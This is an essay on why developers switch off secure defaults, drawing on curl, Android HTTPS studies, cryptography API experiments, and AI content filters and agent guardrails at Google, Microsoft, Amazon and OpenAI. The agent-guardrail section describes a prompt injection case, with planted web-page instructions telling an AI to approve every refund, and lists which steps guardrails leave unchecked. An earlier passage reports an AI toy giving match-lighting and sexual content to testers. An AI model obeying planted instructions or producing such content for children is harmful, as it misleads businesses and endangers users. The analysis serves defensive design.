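Google turned its filter off by default but barely changed its advice to developers. In 2024 it recommended adjusting the settings only if an application consistently required it, because the baseline suited most uses. It still recommends this, so a developer who follows the advice today has no filter.

The change also affected programs whose developers changed only the model name. A 2024 program that used Gemini 1.5 and never set a threshold had the medium filter. When its developer switched to a Gemini 2.5 model, the program lost the filter but would have kept answering ordinary questions as before. According to Google's Firebase guide, the API still returns safety ratings under Block none but not under Off, so a developer who logged the ratings to watch for trouble could lose those too.

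Some official pages are out of date. In July 2026, Google's cloud documentation gave Off as the default in its explanation of thresholds, but further down, its instructions for developers who send plain web requests still marked "block medium and above" as the default. A developer who read only those instructions and left the setting out would wrongly believe that a medium filter was running. The Firebase guide describes every threshold but names no default.

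### Does a safer model make the filter unnecessary?

Google's stated reason for the change is "the model's inherent safety". A decent argument for this is that as models improve, they produce fewer harmful answers for a filter to catch, while the number of harmless answers it wrongly flags still depends on how many it sees.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. If one answer in 100 is harmful, then in a million answers the filter blocks 8,000 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Most developers would accept that. If the model improves until one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the same filter blocks 80 harmful answers and still blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. It is then reasonable to let each developer decide whether to use it.

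Harmful answers are more common in some applications than in others. A recipe assistant may never produce one, but a companion app whose instructions tell the model to flirt may produce them often, and both developers get the same default. Google warns in its cloud documentation that its models "can still generate harmful responses, especially when they're explicitly prompted". The argument that the model's training justifies leaving filters off is weakest for the jailbreak filter, which looks for prompts designed to get round safety measures. People write such prompts to defeat that training.

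Google offers no figures with its claim. To support it, the company would need to run the same prompts with the filters off and with them set to medium, then report for each category and model how many harmful answers only the filter stopped and how many harmless ones it blocked. The prompts would have to include jailbreaks, long conversations and applications whose instructions push the model towards harmful answers, because an average over everyday traffic would hide these cases. Google has the traffic to do this well. Outsiders could run a smaller version, since anyone with access can change the thresholds for each request.

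Inappropriate content can get through in AI products sold to the public. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published tests of several AI toys in its annual *Trouble in Toyland* report. Kumma, a teddy bear that the company FoloToy sold with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model, told testers how to light matches and talked about sexual practices. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access, and FoloToy temporarily took the bear off sale.

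The testers used the bear as a child would, so their results don't show whether FoloToy skipped OpenAI's free moderation scores or used them badly. Those scores are meant to catch content like the sexual talk. But a general-purpose filter would probably allow instructions for lighting a match, even if it were on by default, because they are harmless to an adult. A toy maker needs a check written for children, and no provider can switch that on without knowing who the customers are.

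### The legal duty to ship secure defaults

From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to supply most of the hardware and software products it covers in a secure-by-default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. The duty probably doesn't reach a model API sold on its own, because the Act covers a remote service only where the product's manufacturer designed it, or had it designed under its own responsibility, and the product would lose a function without it. An AI teddy bear is a product under the Act, but an outside company's model that it calls most likely doesn't count as part of it under this test, although the toy maker must take due care when it builds in components from others. The Act also concerns cybersecurity risks, such as unauthorised access and data theft.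 It would clearly cover a bear that leaks recordings of children, but a bear that talks about sex would fall under other laws, such as those on toy safety.

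## Why do developers switch off protection that is on by default?

Developers usually switch off a default protection because it has stopped something they need from working. The network library curl has checked server certificates by default since October 2002, so a program skips the check only if its developer adds a line to turn it off. On 10 February 2025, curl's author, Daniel Stenberg, searched GitHub for two versions of that line. The one that sets the option to FALSE matched about 140,000 repositories, and the one that sets it to 0 gave another 153,000 matches. He reported the counts in *disabling cert checks* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) and added that a quick look turned up many genuine and mostly sloppy cases.

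The search can't show what share of programs using curl switch off the check, because programs that keep the default contain no such line. It also misses programs that reach curl through a programming language with other option names. Some of the lines it does count run only under certain conditions, or belong to programs that compare the certificate with a stored fingerprint instead, a technique called pinning. Still, the counts show that developers have kept doing this through two decades of a safe default. It isn't confined to hobby projects, as Stenberg lists three vulnerabilities of this kind from 2024, in Google's Nest devices, the office suite Collabora Online and TCPDF, a library for making PDF files.

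### How many Android apps kept the stricter default?

Measuring how often developers switch off a default protection requires a sample that includes programs whose developers left it on. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2021) used such a sample of 1,335,322 free Android apps, all updated at least once since August 2016. That month Android 7 introduced a configuration file in which developers can set rules for an app's network connections without writing code. In 2018 Android 9 began blocking plain HTTP, which has no encryption and no certificate to check, unless an app's developer allowed it. The new default covered only apps built for Android 9 or later, but by November 2019 Google required all new apps and updates in its store to be built for those versions.

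Of all the apps, 99,212 (7%) had a custom configuration file, and 88,174 of those (88.87%) weakened the default, mostly by allowing HTTP again. Only 0.67% used the file to add pinning. The high share that weakened protection is partly explained by the default, which was already close to the strictest setting, so most reasons to customize it were to loosen something.

The share of all apps that kept the default is more informative, and the configuration file alone doesn't give it. Developers can also allow HTTP with a one-line flag in the app's manifest, the file that describes the app to Android. Oltrogge and colleagues found 174,369 apps that did so without having a configuration file. Their counts for the 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later work out like this:

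| What the app allows | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No plain HTTP (the default) | 307,481 | 54% |
| HTTP for named domains only | 26,937 | 5% |
| HTTP everywhere, through the configuration file | 57,123 | 10% |
| HTTP everywhere, through the one-line flag | 174,369 | 31% |

A little over half of these apps kept the protection. Possemato and Fratantonio (2020) got almost the same result for popular apps in *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android*. They downloaded 108,542 apps in spring 2020, of which 65,722 were built for Android 9 or later. At most 35,789 of those (54%) blocked HTTP. Google announced a higher figure, according to Trend Micro's *Mobile Security*: 80% of Android apps encrypted their traffic by default, up from 0% at the start of 2018. Different definitions explain only part of the gap, because adding the apps that allow HTTP for named domains raises the share in the table to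 only 59%.

Even the lower figure is a large success for a default, because hundreds of thousands of apps gained protection, most without their developers configuring anything. But close to half of the apps opted out, far more than a designer would expect from the claim that most developers keep the default.

Opting out exposed user data. Oltrogge and colleagues picked 20 random apps that allowed HTTP, ran them and watched the traffic. Thirteen sent user data unencrypted. Most of it was advertising and tracking data, but a smart-home app and a school app sent user names and passwords. The researchers also chose 20 apps likely to handle sensitive data. Eleven used HTTP, and all 11 exposed login details. The problem was not limited to amateurs. Apps with more downloads were more likely to have a custom file, and in 2019 Google's own Gmail app shipped with a setting that let an attacker who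 could get a certificate onto the phone intercept its traffic.

Oltrogge and colleagues also say that allowing HTTP was usually unnecessary because the servers often supported encryption, but their data support a weaker claim. They could check only the 34,246 apps that named particular domains, and they found working encrypted connections for 8,935 of them, about a quarter.

### What happened when the store tried to catch unsafe apps

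In 2016 and 2017 Google announced that Google Play would reject apps whose code accepts invalid certificates. To test this, Oltrogge and colleagues submitted 18 variations of unsafe certificate code, posing as a developer who had left it in by accident. Google Play blocked only an app that displayed web pages and ignored every certificate error, and an app that contained an old version of a crash-reporting library. When the researchers put the same web-page code behind a debugging switch, the store accepted it. It also accepted an app that checked no certificates at all, even after they renamed the faulty component "TrustAllTrustManager".

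They then ran a static-analysis tool on 15,000 random apps from the store and found vulnerable certificate code in 5,511 of them (37%). The tool didn't check whether the code ever runs and couldn't separate developers' code from library code, so the figure has the same weakness as the early counts of ECB and constant keys.

Studies that run the apps and try to intercept their traffic have produced widely varying results. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (Pourali, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested 7,826 apps and found at least one insecure connection in 6.4% of those from Google Play and 55.3% of those from a large Chinese store. *Okara* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to tap through 37,349 apps from Google Play and another Chinese store, and could intercept traffic from 8,374 (22.4%). The typical vulnerable app had been vulnerable for more than 1,300 days. Automatic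 testing misses connections that an app makes only after a login, so the 6.4% is probably too low, just as the 37% is probably too high.

Android's built-in certificate check is sound and on by default. Each of these insecure apps contains code that replaces it, but often the app's developer didn't write that code.

### How one library can switch off validation for a whole app

Java, the language of many Android apps, has functions that replace the certificate check for every later connection that relies on the default. Any code in the app can call them, including a library that the developer added for an unrelated purpose. Pourali and colleagues call this validation hijacking and found it in 524 of the 1,529 insecure apps from the Chinese store and in 68 of the 322 insecure apps from Google Play.

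Tencent's crash-reporting library, Bugly, replaces Android's default certificate check with one that accepts bad certificates. Divoom, a pixel-art app with more than 500,000 downloads, included Bugly only to get crash reports. The app's own login form stayed safe because it used a separate network library, but its Facebook and Twitter logins relied on the default check. The researchers intercepted a login token from them that opened their test accounts.

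In 417 of the insecure Chinese apps, several components replaced the default, and the last one to do so determined how the app checked certificates. Pourali and colleagues reported the problem to the makers of Bugly, who refused to treat it as a fault. Google acknowledged the problem but replied that it could not fix it "without introducing app compatibility risks", because too many apps already depended on the unsafe behaviour. It was considering warnings in its programming tools.

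### Why developers do it

Testing is the most familiar reason. Stenberg lists common reasons validation fails for an honest developer: the test server's name differs from the one in the certificate, the certificate has expired, the device's clock is wrong, or its list of trusted authorities is old or missing. Developers also intercept their own app's traffic to find bugs, and a correct check blocks them as it would an attacker. He thinks almost all of these cases have a proper fix that is "just usually a little more work". A reader who develops an embedded device replied that his product had no list of authorities and no way to load one, so his team turned both checks off for customers as well. They had since added proper checking, but customers would have to opt in.

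Many developers weaken the default because a supplier instructs them to. Possemato and Fratantonio traced common configuration files to the documentation of advertising libraries, several of which included instructions to allow HTTP throughout the app, sometimes with misleading arguments for why this was fine. Some of these demands were harmless, such as that of Facebook's advertising library, which needed an exception only for the phone's own internal address. Others put everything in the app at risk so that the library could show adverts from servers without encryption, and app developers who depend on advertising income have little choice but to comply.

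Developers also spread these settings by copying them. Oltrogge and colleagues found 1,609 apps whose developers had pasted in an unchanged sample from the documentation of MoPub, an advertising service. The sample allowed HTTP everywhere except on the placeholder domain example.com, so it protected only a site that none of the apps used.

Developers sometimes switch off default protection out of carelessness, but often they are responding reasonably to pressure, since they have a visible failure, a deadline and a one-line fix.

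### Three ways to allow exceptions safely

Android's designers knew that developers would need exceptions, and their best answer may be a section of the configuration file that applies only during debugging. Android ignores that section in a finished app, and Google Play refuses apps still in debugging mode, so forgetting to remove the exception does no harm. Oltrogge and colleagues found this section in 10,085 apps. They also found 41 apps that trusted an interception tool's certificate in their ordinary settings, which could let anyone with that tool's key intercept the apps' traffic. The count of 41 is a minimum, since the researchers recognised the tools only by name. No study has measured how many unsafe releases the debugging section prevented.

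The configuration file also lets developers allow HTTP for a single domain and keep the protection elsewhere, but about 90% of the 258,429 apps in the table that allowed HTTP allowed it everywhere. The one-line flag, which can only allow HTTP everywhere, was by far the most popular method. Narrow exceptions are also easier to get wrong. In 1,310 apps, the developer had entered a full web address where the file expects only a host name, and Android ignored the rule without reporting an error.

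Narrow exceptions didn't suit advertising either, because adverts come through so many companies that a developer can't list their domains in advance. Possemato and Fratantonio designed an extension that attaches the exception to a component of the app, so the advertising library could use HTTP while the login code could not. This fits the reason for the exception better than a list of domains does.

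The third answer, a check by the store, failed in practice because it was easy to evade. Oltrogge and colleagues note that existing research tools would have caught the apps they submitted, so the check could have been harder to evade.

### When a content filter blocks legitimate work

Developers complain about content filters for much the same reason as they complain about certificate checks. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described a service that transcribes doctors' dictation and was expanding to psychologists and psychiatrists. Their notes have to record whether a patient is at risk, and phrases such as "no self-injury intentions" kept triggering the filter. He had already loosened the filter as far as the settings allowed and asked for an exemption. He warned that his company would have to change providers.

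A moderator from Microsoft's external support staff agreed that the notes were harmless and said the self-harm filter was deliberately conservative. The moderator wrote that Microsoft granted narrow exceptions, but only for controlled clinical settings with documented safeguards. In the meantime, Müller could send the model only passages that a clinician had redacted or approved, or label each note as psychiatric and written by an authenticated clinician. But redacting the risk assessment would remove a part of the note that the clinician has to record. The label might help, but anyone could type it, so a filter that relied on it would be easy to bypass.

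In another complaint, *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, Rehman (2025) reported that customers' phone numbers set off Azure's default filter, which left transcripts missing from emails and wrong values in text messages. A moderator accepted this diagnosis, but it is doubtful because none of Azure's four adjustable categories covers personal data, which Microsoft lists under a separate control. The fault may have been elsewhere in his system. Müller could also have mistaken a refusal by the model for a block by the filter, since the two can look alike.

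Complaints like these come from the people with the worst problems, so they don't show how often filters misfire. They do illustrate how filters differ from certificate checks. A failed certificate check normally has a cause that the developer can fix, such as an expired certificate. When a filter blocks an accurate clinical note, the note has no error to fix. The developer can only loosen the filter, change the text or stop using the service, and loosening the filter may be the right choice.

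This also limits how much a debugging mode can help with content filters. A developer might want one to see what the model produces without a filter, and it would suit that purpose. But Müller's trouble came from real notes in routine clinical work, where a debugging exception no longer applies.

### Who may weaken a filter at each provider?

On Azure, any customer may change the blocking threshold for each category, but turning a filter off requires Microsoft's approval. The same rule appeared in Microsoft's *Content filtering* in October 2024, when customers also needed approval to receive the filter's ratings without any blocking. In December 2025 Microsoft accepted applications for full control only from "managed customers" and wasn't taking on new managed customers, so a small company like Müller's might have had no way to apply. Within a customer's own organisation, according to Microsoft,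 only someone with a senior role on the account can create or change a filter configuration, so a programmer annoyed by a block may have to ask a colleague.

Azure's rules for agents, a feature still in preview in June 2026, have a gap. If a developer gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model has a violence check but the agent's guardrail has no such check on tool calls, so the agent's tool calls aren't checked for violence.

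Google's cloud service restricts the wrong setting. According to Google, "Block none", which turns off filtering but keeps the safety ratings, isn't available to all users. "Off" removes the ratings too, yet it needs no permission and is the default for newer models. The restriction probably dates from when filters were on by default. On the separate Gemini API, any developer can set the adjustable filters to any threshold.

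Amazon leaves the decision to the customer's administrators. Since April 2026 an administrator has been able to impose a guardrail on every request to a model from any account in the organisation, except requests to models the administrator excludes. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), the service enforces the union of the organisation's, the account's and the application's guardrails, so a developer can add checks but can't remove the administrator's. The feature supports every kind of guardrail, including content filters and banned topics, except automated reasoning checks. Including those will cause runtime failures, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*.

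### Which rules does the evidence favour?

The Android evidence favours Amazon's rule for combining guardrails, which applies the union of them all, so a careless component can't remove a check that an administrator has imposed. Bugly could replace the certificate check for a whole app because Java lets the last component to set the rule override the others without anyone finding out. Azure's rule for agents is closer to Java's, but it's less dangerous because someone with the senior role has to create the weaker guardrail first. Amazon's weakness is that a company gets no filters unless an administrator thinks to set them up, and the previous section gave good reasons to expect that many companies won't have such an administrator.

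Azure has a better starting point than Android, and it sensibly separates loosening a filter from turning it off. On Android, the broadest exception took one line and a narrow one took more work, and nine in ten of the apps that opted out used the broadest one. Azure makes the broader change harder, since a developer can loosen the filter for one category in a few minutes but has to apply to turn it off. No experiment has tested whether this leads developers to choose narrower exceptions, but I expect it does.

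There is less evidence for the approval process itself. Google Play's check is the closest equivalent in the Android studies, and it let through 16 of 18 unsafe submissions. Microsoft has an easier job because it can read the filter settings directly, whereas Google had to work out from the code what an app would do. But nobody outside Microsoft knows how many applications it receives, how long they take or what share it grants. Because the process is closed to most customers, some may also switch providers, a problem that certificate validation never had. If Müller's company moves to the Gemini API to escape the self-harm filter, it will by default lose the other filters too.

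An exception like the one Possemato and Fratantonio proposed would serve him better. It would cover only self-harm, in notes from authenticated clinicians, and leave the filter in place for everything else the company builds. Azure's settings partly support this, because a customer can attach different filters to different deployments of a model and set the filters for prompts and answers separately. But they lack a quick way to go from the loosest threshold to none for a single category in a single deployment.

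## Does a simpler interface produce safer code?

A simpler interface makes code safer on the tasks it covers, but developers still make mistakes on related tasks it doesn't cover. The count of misuse in Python projects could not show that simplicity makes code safer, because careful programmers may prefer simple libraries. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, avoided this problem by assigning libraries to 256 Python developers largely at random.

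### The experiment

The researchers emailed about 52,000 people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub. They offered no pay and did not mention cryptography. Participants imagined working on an app for volunteers who document pollution or human trafficking in dangerous places, where someone might confiscate and hack the volunteers' devices. Participants wrote and ran their code in a web browser.

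Three of the five libraries were advertised as easy to use: cryptography.io (the library called cryptography in the count of Python projects), Google's Keyczar, and PyNaCl. The other two, PyCrypto and M2Crypto, were not. PyCrypto was the most popular Python library for encryption at the time, and M2Crypto gives Python programs access to the long-established OpenSSL. Both leave the programmer to choose the cipher, the mode and the IV.

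Of the 256 developers, 149 worked on symmetric encryption, in which one key both encrypts and decrypts. They had to generate a key and store it in a password-protected file, then encrypt and decrypt some text. The other 107 worked on asymmetric encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. They had to create and store a pair of keys, encrypt and decrypt, and validate a certificate.

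Two reviewers read every solution to judge whether it worked. Only the 396 working solutions received a security score, and a solution counted as insecure if it contained a single bad choice, such as a constant IV or an unencrypted key file.

### What an odds ratio of 19 means

Acar and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. If a share $p$ of solutions is secure, the odds of a secure solution are

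$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the odds ratio is one library's odds divided by another's. The table compares each library with PyCrypto on the symmetric tasks. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Library | Odds ratio for working code | Odds ratio for secure code, if it works | 95% interval for secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2Crypto | 0.26 | 2.2 | 0.7 to 7 |
| cryptography.io | 1.7 | 19 | 8 to 48 |
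| Keyczar | 0.10 | 25 | 6 to 95 |
| PyNaCl | 1.6 | 11 | 4 to 29 |

The published figure of 19 is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that solutions were 19 times as likely to be secure. In *Write, Read, or Fix?*, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024) report that 15% of the working PyCrypto solutions to the symmetric tasks were secure, compared with 70% for cryptography.io, a share nearly five times as large. The odds of a solution being secure were 0.18 and 2.33, which gives a ratio of about 13. The published 19 comes from a statistical model that also allows for each person writing several solutions, and such models tend to give larger ratios.

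Even so, the effect is very large. All three libraries promoted as usable did better than PyCrypto by a statistically significant margin, but M2Crypto did not.

### Why Keyczar's first place needs care

Keyczar had the highest odds ratio for security, but few participants got it to work. They produced working solutions for 16 of 40 symmetric tasks, 12 of them secure, and for 7 of 51 asymmetric tasks, 6 of them secure. The library had no public function for generating a key, because its designers expected people to do that on the command line, and its documentation was an 11-page technical report. One participant left a comment complaining about the documentation.

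Many participants assigned to Keyczar gave up. Of the 136 who agreed to take part and got its symmetric tasks, 26 reached the closing survey, compared with 48 of 136 for PyCrypto. Those who got the code running were probably more skilled or more patient than the average participant, which may account for some of Keyczar's apparent safety.

A fairer measure is the share of all tasks that ended in code that both worked and was secure. On the symmetric tasks, that share was roughly 13% for PyCrypto, 30% for Keyczar and 63% for cryptography.io. This measure still overstates Keyczar's success because it leaves out everyone who quit. Acar and colleagues point out that a developer who can't get Keyczar working might turn to PyCrypto, which participants liked better.

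### Confident and wrong

In the closing survey, participants looked at their own code again and rated its security. In 78 of the 396 cases (20%), participants agreed that their solution was secure when reviewers had found it insecure. Users of the simpler libraries made this error somewhat less often, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A security background did not protect participants from the error.

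Participants did worst on certificate validation. Only 24 of the 107 who attempted the asymmetric tasks wrote a working validator, and none of these validators was secure. Most forgot to check the host name, the expiry date, or whether the issuer was allowed to issue certificates. PyCrypto did not support the task, and users of Keyczar and PyNaCl could only verify the signature by hand.

With 24 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as one in eight, which would be far too low for the check that protects every login. Android's built-in validation is sound until somebody replaces it, so it makes sense for the connection function to validate the certificate itself and for ordinary developers never to write the check.

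### Where the simple libraries ran out

The results for symmetric encryption strongly support simpler interfaces. Nobody who used cryptography.io, Keyczar or PyNaCl made a security mistake in the encryption itself. PyCrypto users wrote 29 solutions with a constant IV and 23 with a weak mode, many of them based on code from blogs and Stack Overflow.

But encryption doesn't protect a file if its key is exposed, and storing the key was a separate task. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into a key. Of its 29 users on the symmetric tasks, 17 wrote their own, often using a plain hash instead of a slow one. Developers who have just used a library that makes encryption hard to get wrong have little reason to suspect that the code they write next to handle the key is dangerous.

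The results for cryptography.io show the same thing within one library. It has a simple layer called "recipes" and a low-level layer called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials, in which the programmer picks details such as the algorithm and the salt. Encrypting text needs only a recipe, but storing a key under a password needs hazmat. In that task, ten users chose a constant salt and seven left the key unencrypted.

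The next table gives the share of working solutions that were secure in the original experiment and in Fulton and colleagues' partial replication.

| Task | PyCrypto, 2017 study | cryptography.io, 2017 study | PyCrypto, 2024 study | cryptography.io, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt | 20% | 100% | 7 of 14 | 10 of 11 |
| Generate and store a key | 5% | 30% | 6 of 16 | 4 of 9 |

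In both studies, cryptography.io has a large lead on the task its recipes cover. On key storage, its users mostly failed in 2017, and in 2024 they did about as well as PyCrypto's. Comparing the two tasks within cryptography.io is more convincing than comparing libraries, because the same people wrote both solutions. But key storage is the harder task, so the missing recipe can't fully explain the worse results.

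Acar and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the asymmetric tasks, most of which need hazmat. On these tasks, the advantage of cryptography.io over PyCrypto nearly disappears. Multiplying the odds ratio of 19 by the model's correction for asymmetric tasks, 0.08, leaves about 1.5. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to the study's list of errors, cryptography.io users made all their asymmetric errors in certificate validation and none when generating key pairs or encrypting with them.

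Most PyCrypto users couldn't write a working validator, and solutions that didn't work received no security score. So cryptography.io lost points because its users could write validators that worked but were insecure. The key-storage results are better evidence that a low-level layer is dangerous.

### How far to trust the result

The experiment compared whole libraries, including their documentation. Keyczar and cryptography.io were both simple, but Keyczar was badly documented and cryptography.io was well documented. Five libraries are too few to fully separate the effect of simplicity from that of documentation. Acar and colleagues acknowledge this, and think documentation and code examples explain more of the differences in whether code worked than simplicity does.

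The participants were also more active on GitHub than the others invited, and only about one in 200 of those invited ended up in the results. The instructions had warned them that an attacker might seize the devices, so the study measures what people do once they have decided to encrypt. The password-storage experiments showed that many people never make that decision.

One scoring rule probably made the simple libraries look worse than they are. The reviewers accepted modes such as CBC without any check that the ciphertext was intact, so the recipe layer of cryptography.io and PyNaCl's standard functions got no credit for detecting tampering automatically.

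Fulton and colleagues repeated only part of the design. They paid 112 programmers, about two thirds of them freelancers and the rest recruited through university mailing lists, to do the symmetric tasks with the 2016 versions of PyCrypto or cryptography.io. Among the 35 who wrote code from scratch, as in the original study, 70% of the working cryptography.io solutions were secure, compared with 43% for PyCrypto (odds ratio 4.7, interval 1.4 to 19). The effect was in the same direction as in the original study but much smaller.

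Cryptography.io's security advantage shrinks further if failed attempts count. This time, participants got their code working in 59% of tasks with cryptography.io and 83% with PyCrypto, a difference that could be due to chance. Their code both worked and was secure in 41% of all cryptography.io tasks and 36% of all PyCrypto tasks, which is practically a tie. The main change since 2017 is that PyCrypto's users did much better. Better online advice by 2022 may be part of the reason, as may the pay, which kept people from quitting. With 35 participants, chance may also have contributed.

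The other two groups received finished code with planted faults. One group could only read it and comment, and the other could run it and fix it. The library made no significant difference to security in either group. Readers found 75 of the 185 planted security flaws, while fixers found 24 of 200, and 31 of the 40 fixers moved on as soon as the code ran. The ready-made tests and a small bonus for finding ordinary bugs probably encouraged the fixers to stop there. Still, a simple interface seems to prevent mistakes while people write code, but not to help them notice mistakes in existing code.

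### What a guardrail has to cover

Guardrails have neighboring tasks of their own. A developer who adds a check to a chatbot usually pictures one typed question and one written answer, and current applications do much more than that:

- Streaming: the program shows the answer word by word, so a check that waits for the complete text comes after the user has read it.
- Tool calls: the model can send an email or issue a refund, and the harm may lie in the action while the text around it is harmless.
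- Images: a check that reads only text misses a request written on a photographed sheet of paper.
- Long conversations: a user can spread a request over ten innocent-looking messages, so the check needs the history as well as the latest message.
- Several agents: one agent may pass the work to another, which has its own instructions and tools.

A toolkit that makes the first question and answer easy to guard but leaves the rest to the developer has a gap like PyNaCl's lack of key storage. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, criticizes most existing guardrails because they weren't built to protect operations such as function calls.

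### The OpenAI Agents SDK, step by step

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents in Python or JavaScript. Its guardrails are functions that the developer writes and attaches to an agent or a tool. Suppose a shop builds a front-desk agent that reads customers' messages and passes complaints to a refunds agent. The developer attaches one input guardrail and one output guardrail, both to the front-desk agent, because customers talk to that one.

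A customer writes in, and the input guardrail checks the message. By default, this check runs alongside the agent, so it may finish late. The front desk then hands the conversation to the refunds agent. Any input guardrails on the refunds agent would not run, because it isn't the first agent in the chain. Tool guardrails wouldn't help either, because OpenAI doesn't treat a handoff as an ordinary tool call.

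The refunds agent next searches the web for the courier's policy. Web search is a hosted tool, which runs on OpenAI's side, and according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails don't apply to hosted tools. So if someone has planted instructions on the courier's page telling any AI model to approve every claim, those instructions reach the model without passing through a tool guardrail.

Then the agent calls the shop's own refund function. Tool guardrails cover function tools like this one, but only if the developer has attached one to the function, and in this example nobody has. Finally, the refunds agent writes the reply to the customer. The output guardrail never runs because it is attached to the front-desk agent, which didn't write the reply, so only one of the developer's two guardrails did anything.

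The same rules apply to the rest of the toolkit:

| Step in the workflow | Guardrail that covers it |
|---|---|
| User's message to the first agent | That agent's input guardrails |
| Handoff to another agent | None |
| Call to a function the developer wrote | A tool guardrail, if attached to that function |
| Hosted tools, such as web search | None |
| Built-in tools for using a computer, running shell commands or editing files | None |
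| Another agent called as a tool | No direct option for a tool guardrail |
| Final answer | Output guardrails of the agent that writes it |

The row on shell commands is the most worrying, because a shell can delete files or send data anywhere the machine can reach. The mechanism called a guardrail doesn't check the command, though the developer can check it in other ways.

Arcjet, a security company with a rival product, reviewed OpenAI's documentation in September 2026 and reports that tool guardrails can now also attach to tools from local servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. At that time, they did not cover handoffs, hosted tools or the built-in tools. The release notes in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* list a fix that stops tools from running in a streamed answer after an input guardrail has tripped.

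### Is this a design fault?

OpenAI attaches guardrails to agents because different agents often need different checks. A check for homework questions makes sense for the agent that first receives users' requests, but it would be wasted on one that only looks up parcel numbers. Running every check at every step would slow the application, cost more and produce more false positives.

A guardrail written next to an agent does not protect that agent everywhere in the chain, though its placement suggests that it does. OpenAI's guide states these limits plainly. It warns developers not to rely only on agent-level checks in a workflow with a managing agent, and advises them to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. This is good advice, but developers then have to remember to add protection manually for every tool, and the professional teams in Finifter and Wagner's study often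 forgot manual protections of this kind.

The SDK already has a mechanism that avoids this problem. A developer can mark a tool as needing human approval, and the run then pauses before that tool acts. Because the rule belongs to the tool, it applies whichever agent makes the call, even after a handoff or from an agent nested inside another. People can't approve every action, though, and a shop with thousands of refunds a day would need an automatic check with the same coverage. The closest equivalent would be a guardrail set once for the whole run that covered every tool the developer hadn't exempted.

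Developers who use Amazon's guardrails face a similar gap between working code and secure code. A post on AWS's security blog shows how to extend Bedrock Guardrails to an agent by writing a class with three callbacks, one each for user messages, tool inputs and tool outputs. The code is short, and a competent programmer can adapt it. But many competent programmers in Acar and colleagues' experiment also produced working key files, and most of those files were insecure.

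OpenAI also offers something closer to a recipe in a separate guardrails library. Its GuardrailAgent replaces the ordinary agent and sets up the checks automatically from one configuration file. This is the right direction if the automatic setup covers the awkward steps as well as the easy ones. If it covers only messages and answers, it could do some harm, because a developer who sees "Guardrail" in the agent's name may stop looking for gaps.

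Acar and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt to guardrail toolkits, but nobody has done so. Developers would build the shop's refund system with one of several toolkits, and reviewers would check whether it worked and then attack each step (the message, the web page, the refund and the reply). The Keyczar result suggests reporting the share of all starting participants who finished with a working and protected system, since a developer who abandons a guardrail toolkit can ship the application without it.

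## Can the name or type of a setting mislead developers?

A badly designed setting can lead developers to switch protection off while they are trying to switch it on. The best-documented case is the host-name check in curl. In 2012 Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, reported finding this line in the PHP library that Amazon gave online shops for taking payments:

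```php
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

Amazon's code set curl's host name check to `true`, which looks like turning the check on but turned it off. The option took a number. With 0, curl skipped the check. With 1, the certificate had to contain a host name, but any name would do. With 2, the default, the name had to match the server. PHP converts `true` to 1, so a shop running Amazon's code would accept a genuine certificate for any domain, and an attacker on the network could pose as Amazon and collect customers' payment details. Leaving the line out would have kept the default, and the check would have worked.

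Developers had a reason to expect `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to be a true-or-false option, because `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER`, which is usually set alongside it, is one. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` controls whether curl checks the certificate's signature. One of PayPal's PHP libraries had set both options to `FALSE`. In April 2012 PayPal released a version that set both to `TRUE`. This was safer, since an attacker now needed a genuine certificate for some domain, but the host-name check stayed off. Another PayPal library had its own function with a clear name, `setHttpTrustAllConnection`, which passed the opposite of its argument to both options. A developer who told it not to trust all connections therefore set both options to 1, which left the host-name check off.

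Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad" but didn't count how many programs contained the mistake. Charron (2012), one of PHP's developers, wrote that people set the option to true or false most of the time, but he gave no figure either. The damage depended on which encryption library curl was using. A contributor to curl's mailing list pointed out that with OpenSSL, the value 1 made a difference only for certificates that lacked a newer field for host names. This left an attacker with fewer certificates to choose from but didn't remove the problem.

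Java's low-level connection interface had a related fault, in a text field called `algorithm`. Java checked the host name if the field contained "HTTPS" but silently skipped the check if it was empty. Several widely used libraries left the field empty and did no check of their own. Few programmers would guess from the name `algorithm` that the field controlled this check.

### How curl changed the setting

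Stenberg, curl's author, replied within a day in *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (daniel.haxx.se, 2012). He complained that the researchers had published without reporting the problem to him. He also noted that their examples were all in PHP, whose developers could have caught the mistake, and that curl has no true-or-false options, only numeric ones. He added that nobody had objected to this option in more than ten years, but that is a weak argument because the faulty line caused no visible error.

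The manual had always described the value 1 correctly, and some on curl's mailing list thought that was enough. Horowitz (2012) suggested that the short answer to the researchers was "RTFM", a rude way of saying "read the manual". In the same message he proposed making 1 behave like 2, since hardly anyone wanted the old behaviour.

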